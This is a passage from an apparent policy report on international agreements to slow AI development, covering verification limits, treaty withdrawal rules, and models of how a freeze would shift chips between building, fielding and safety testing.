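|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Data centers, numbers of chips, training code | Small experiments and better algorithms |
| Running models | Which models run on declared chips | The purpose of the work, without reading its content |
| Military use | Some visible equipment and public contracts | Which decisions depend on AI, and how much |

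The last row is a judgment based on these general principles. Maven, for example, used so little compute that counting chips would hardly distinguish a system that selects wartime targets from an ordinary office service. Inspecting data centers would not reveal drones that carry their own chips.

Katzke and Futerman recommend a treaty on superintelligence projects and separate agreements on particular military systems, such as autonomous drones. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian work, but this would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. It may also be harder now that AI agents do much of the research, since the same chips can run agents for customers and for a lab's own research.

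An agreement also needs rules for ending it. Finke surveyed major arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for when the whole treaty should end. Finke recommends that an agreement last for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming development. Finke also recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. A state that already had enough chips would not have to build one, so its rival might need more warning.

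### Where the freed chips would go

A freeze on building would free each state's chips and engineers for other uses. None of these models combines a freeze with a race to field AI, so the freeze's effect on safety tests must be inferred from several of them.

In the two-period contest with a future weight of 3, each state puts 75 percent of its resources into building. If a freeze forbids building and sets no other rules, each state would probably move those resources into fielding, and could then field up to four times as much as before. Scher's proposal would let companies keep serving existing models during a halt, so they would have a strong incentive to find more customers.

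An agreement to slow building but not fielding could put more pressure on safety tests. Test teams would have more systems to check, and a state that waited for the results would give up the only kind of AI advantage still available to it. Even moving the freed chips to safety research might alarm a rival, because the state could switch them to fielding within days. The risk of a sudden switch would give both sides a reason to field more in advance.

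But a freeze would also make each test take up less of a model's useful life. Suppose a ten-week test prevents losses worth 4 percent of the present prize. If models stay current for 50 weeks, a state gives up 5.6 percent of the prize by testing, so it skips the test. If a freeze keeps the same models current for two years, and untested systems go on causing accidents at the same rate, the state gives up only 2.5 percent and runs the test. Engineers who no longer have a next generation to build could also help with the testing.

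Which effect would be larger probably depends on the kind of fielding. Military AI uses few chips, so extra chips would do little to speed up its fielding, though extra engineers might. Most of the freed compute would probably go to civilian services, where companies can lose customers to domestic as well as foreign rivals. A freeze would therefore more likely weaken tests of commercial AI agents than tests of targeting systems, unless governments required the commercial tests by law.

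Where the freed chips go affects the risk of catastrophe as well as testing. Gan calculates that if the leader alone paused for 12 months and moved its research compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80 to 29 percent. If it instead gave all its compute to customers and stopped safety research too, the chance would be 71 percent. An agreement could therefore require both states to spend part of the freed compute on safety research. In Gan's model, if the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. This holds only if checking the promise raises the cost of monitoring by no more than about a quarter.

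An agreement to slow only fielding would speed up building, which carries the greater danger of a permanent loss of control. Chips that the armed forces and the economy could no longer use would be available for training stronger models, and each state would have more reason to use them that way because its rival could do the same. The agreement would also limit the activity that inspectors find harder to check.
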